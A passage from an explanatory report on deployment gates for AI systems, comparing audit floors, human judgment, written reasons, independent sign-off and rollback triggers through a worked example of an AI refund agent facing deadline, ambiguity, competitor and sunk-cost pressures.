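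The Code also requires independent outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exemptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if it can't find a qualified one, or if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption avoids pointless work on minor updates, but the company should always compare a new model with one that outsiders tested, not with the last exempt one.

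### The refund agent under four pressures

These three designs deal with different problems, so we can't tell from their records which combination is best for an AI system. No study has tested the combinations against each other, so the comparison below is inferred from the earlier cases and example figures.

All five designs require the refund agent to pass the larger audit, which allows at most three serious errors in 7,752 drafts and takes about eight weeks. The simplest design requires nothing more. Each of the other four adds one part to the design before it, in this order: a judged go decision, written reasons for overriding an indicator, independent sign-off, and a rollback trigger.

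Suppose first that the firm has promised customers instant refunds for a sale that begins in six weeks. The team suggests stopping the audit when the sale starts, at about 5,800 drafts, and still allowing three errors. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass 17% of the time instead of 5%. A binding floor rules out this early stop in all five designs, but the deadline pressure then falls on the steps after the audit. A head of customer service who gets the file on Friday for a Monday launch will skim it, and the auditor may get it even later. The firm can address this by giving each of them a minimum reading time, such as three working days.

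An ambiguous result is harder to handle. Suppose the agent passes with exactly three serious errors, all in claims from new accounts. New accounts make a tenth of the claims, so if errors were equally likely everywhere, the chance of all three falling there would be 1 in 1,000. The floor alone still approves the agent. A human judge can let the agent pay only customers with older accounts, or can call the pattern a coincidence. Requiring written reasons doesn't help, because neither of the firm's indicators covers this pattern, so nobody has to write any. The auditor is most likely to object, because the auditor's staff found the errors. Even at 10,000 refunds a week, the weekly trigger would take nearly five weeks on average to fire, after about 19 wrong payments.

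If a rival launches instant refunds, the firm learns nothing about its own agent, but waiting becomes more expensive, which can justify a different decision. At the earlier harm ratio of 20, the firm should refuse an agent that has a 6.6% chance of being unsafe. If the cost of waiting doubles, the ratio falls to 10, the acceptable chance rises to 9.1%, and the firm should approve the same agent. This is risky because the people who estimate the cost of waiting are usually the ones who want to launch, but written reasons at least let the auditor question their estimate. The floor should not change, because a rival's launch doesn't make wrong payments less frequent.

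Money already spent should not affect the decision. Suppose the firm has spent $400,000 on the agent, which has failed two audits. With the floor alone, the team will keep asking for retests, which do little damage if each one is stricter than the last. A judge who approved the budget will want the project to succeed. Written reasons may not reveal this, because the judge is unlikely to cite past spending as a reason to continue. An auditor who had no part in the spending is a better defence. After launch, a rollback makes the money look wasted, so an automatic trigger is safer than one that the head of customer service can delay.

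| Design | Deadline | Ambiguous test | Rival's launch | Money already spent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor alone | Team tries to shorten the audit | Agent passes automatically | Team asks for a looser floor | Team keeps retesting | 8 weeks |
| Floor and judgment | Judge skims the file | Judge may see a coincidence | Judge accepts more risk | Judge defends the project | About 3 more days |
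| Adding written reasons | Reasons are hurried | No help without an indicator | Inflated cost of waiting, but on record | Motive stays hidden | Up to a week more if an indicator warns |
| Adding independent sign-off | Auditor gets the file late | Auditor may share a blind spot | Managers appeal to the board | Mostly holds | About 3 more days, and more refusals |
| Adding a rollback trigger | "We can always undo it" | Trigger fires late | Team asks for a higher threshold | Holds if automatic | None before launch; false alarms later |

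The delays after the audit are guesses, but if they are right, the full gate takes up to two weeks longer than the floor alone. At 50,000 refunds a year, two more weeks of checking drafts costs the firm only about $1,600 in staff time. The same delay would matter far more for the cancer-screening tool, but a hospital could avoid most of it by letting its outside reviewer read the evidence as it comes in.

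Independent sign-off seems to add the most when people are under pressure. In the example of 10,000 proposed expansions, suppose pressure makes the judge careless, so that 180 unsafe ones get through instead of 60. An auditor who is not under pressure and rejects 80% of those brings the number down to 36, fewer than the 60 that a calm judge working alone would let through. If the auditor is also under pressure and rejects only half, 90 get through.

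The trigger can justify taking more risk. An agent that starts making 8 serious errors a week makes about 10 before the weekly trigger stops it, compared with 104 if nobody looks until a quarterly review. If the trigger cuts the harm from an unsafe approval by 90%, the ratio of 20 falls to 2, and the firm can accept a 33% chance that the agent is unsafe. But "we can always undo it" is a good argument only for harm that the trigger counts and stops quickly. It doesn't apply to leaked bank details, which can't be recalled, or to a bank run, which can happen too fast for a weekly trigger. Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw a quarter of its deposits in one day.

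Some parts of a hybrid gate are of little use without others. Written reasons help little unless someone who reads them can refuse the deployment. An auditor needs fixed no-go criteria, because otherwise every refusal is the auditor's opinion against a manager's. Fixed criteria also need someone to watch for the dangers they don't measure, with a deadline for acting on them. The bank examiners had no such deadline. For routine steps that a named person has already approved as a class, fixed criteria and an automatic trigger are probably enough.
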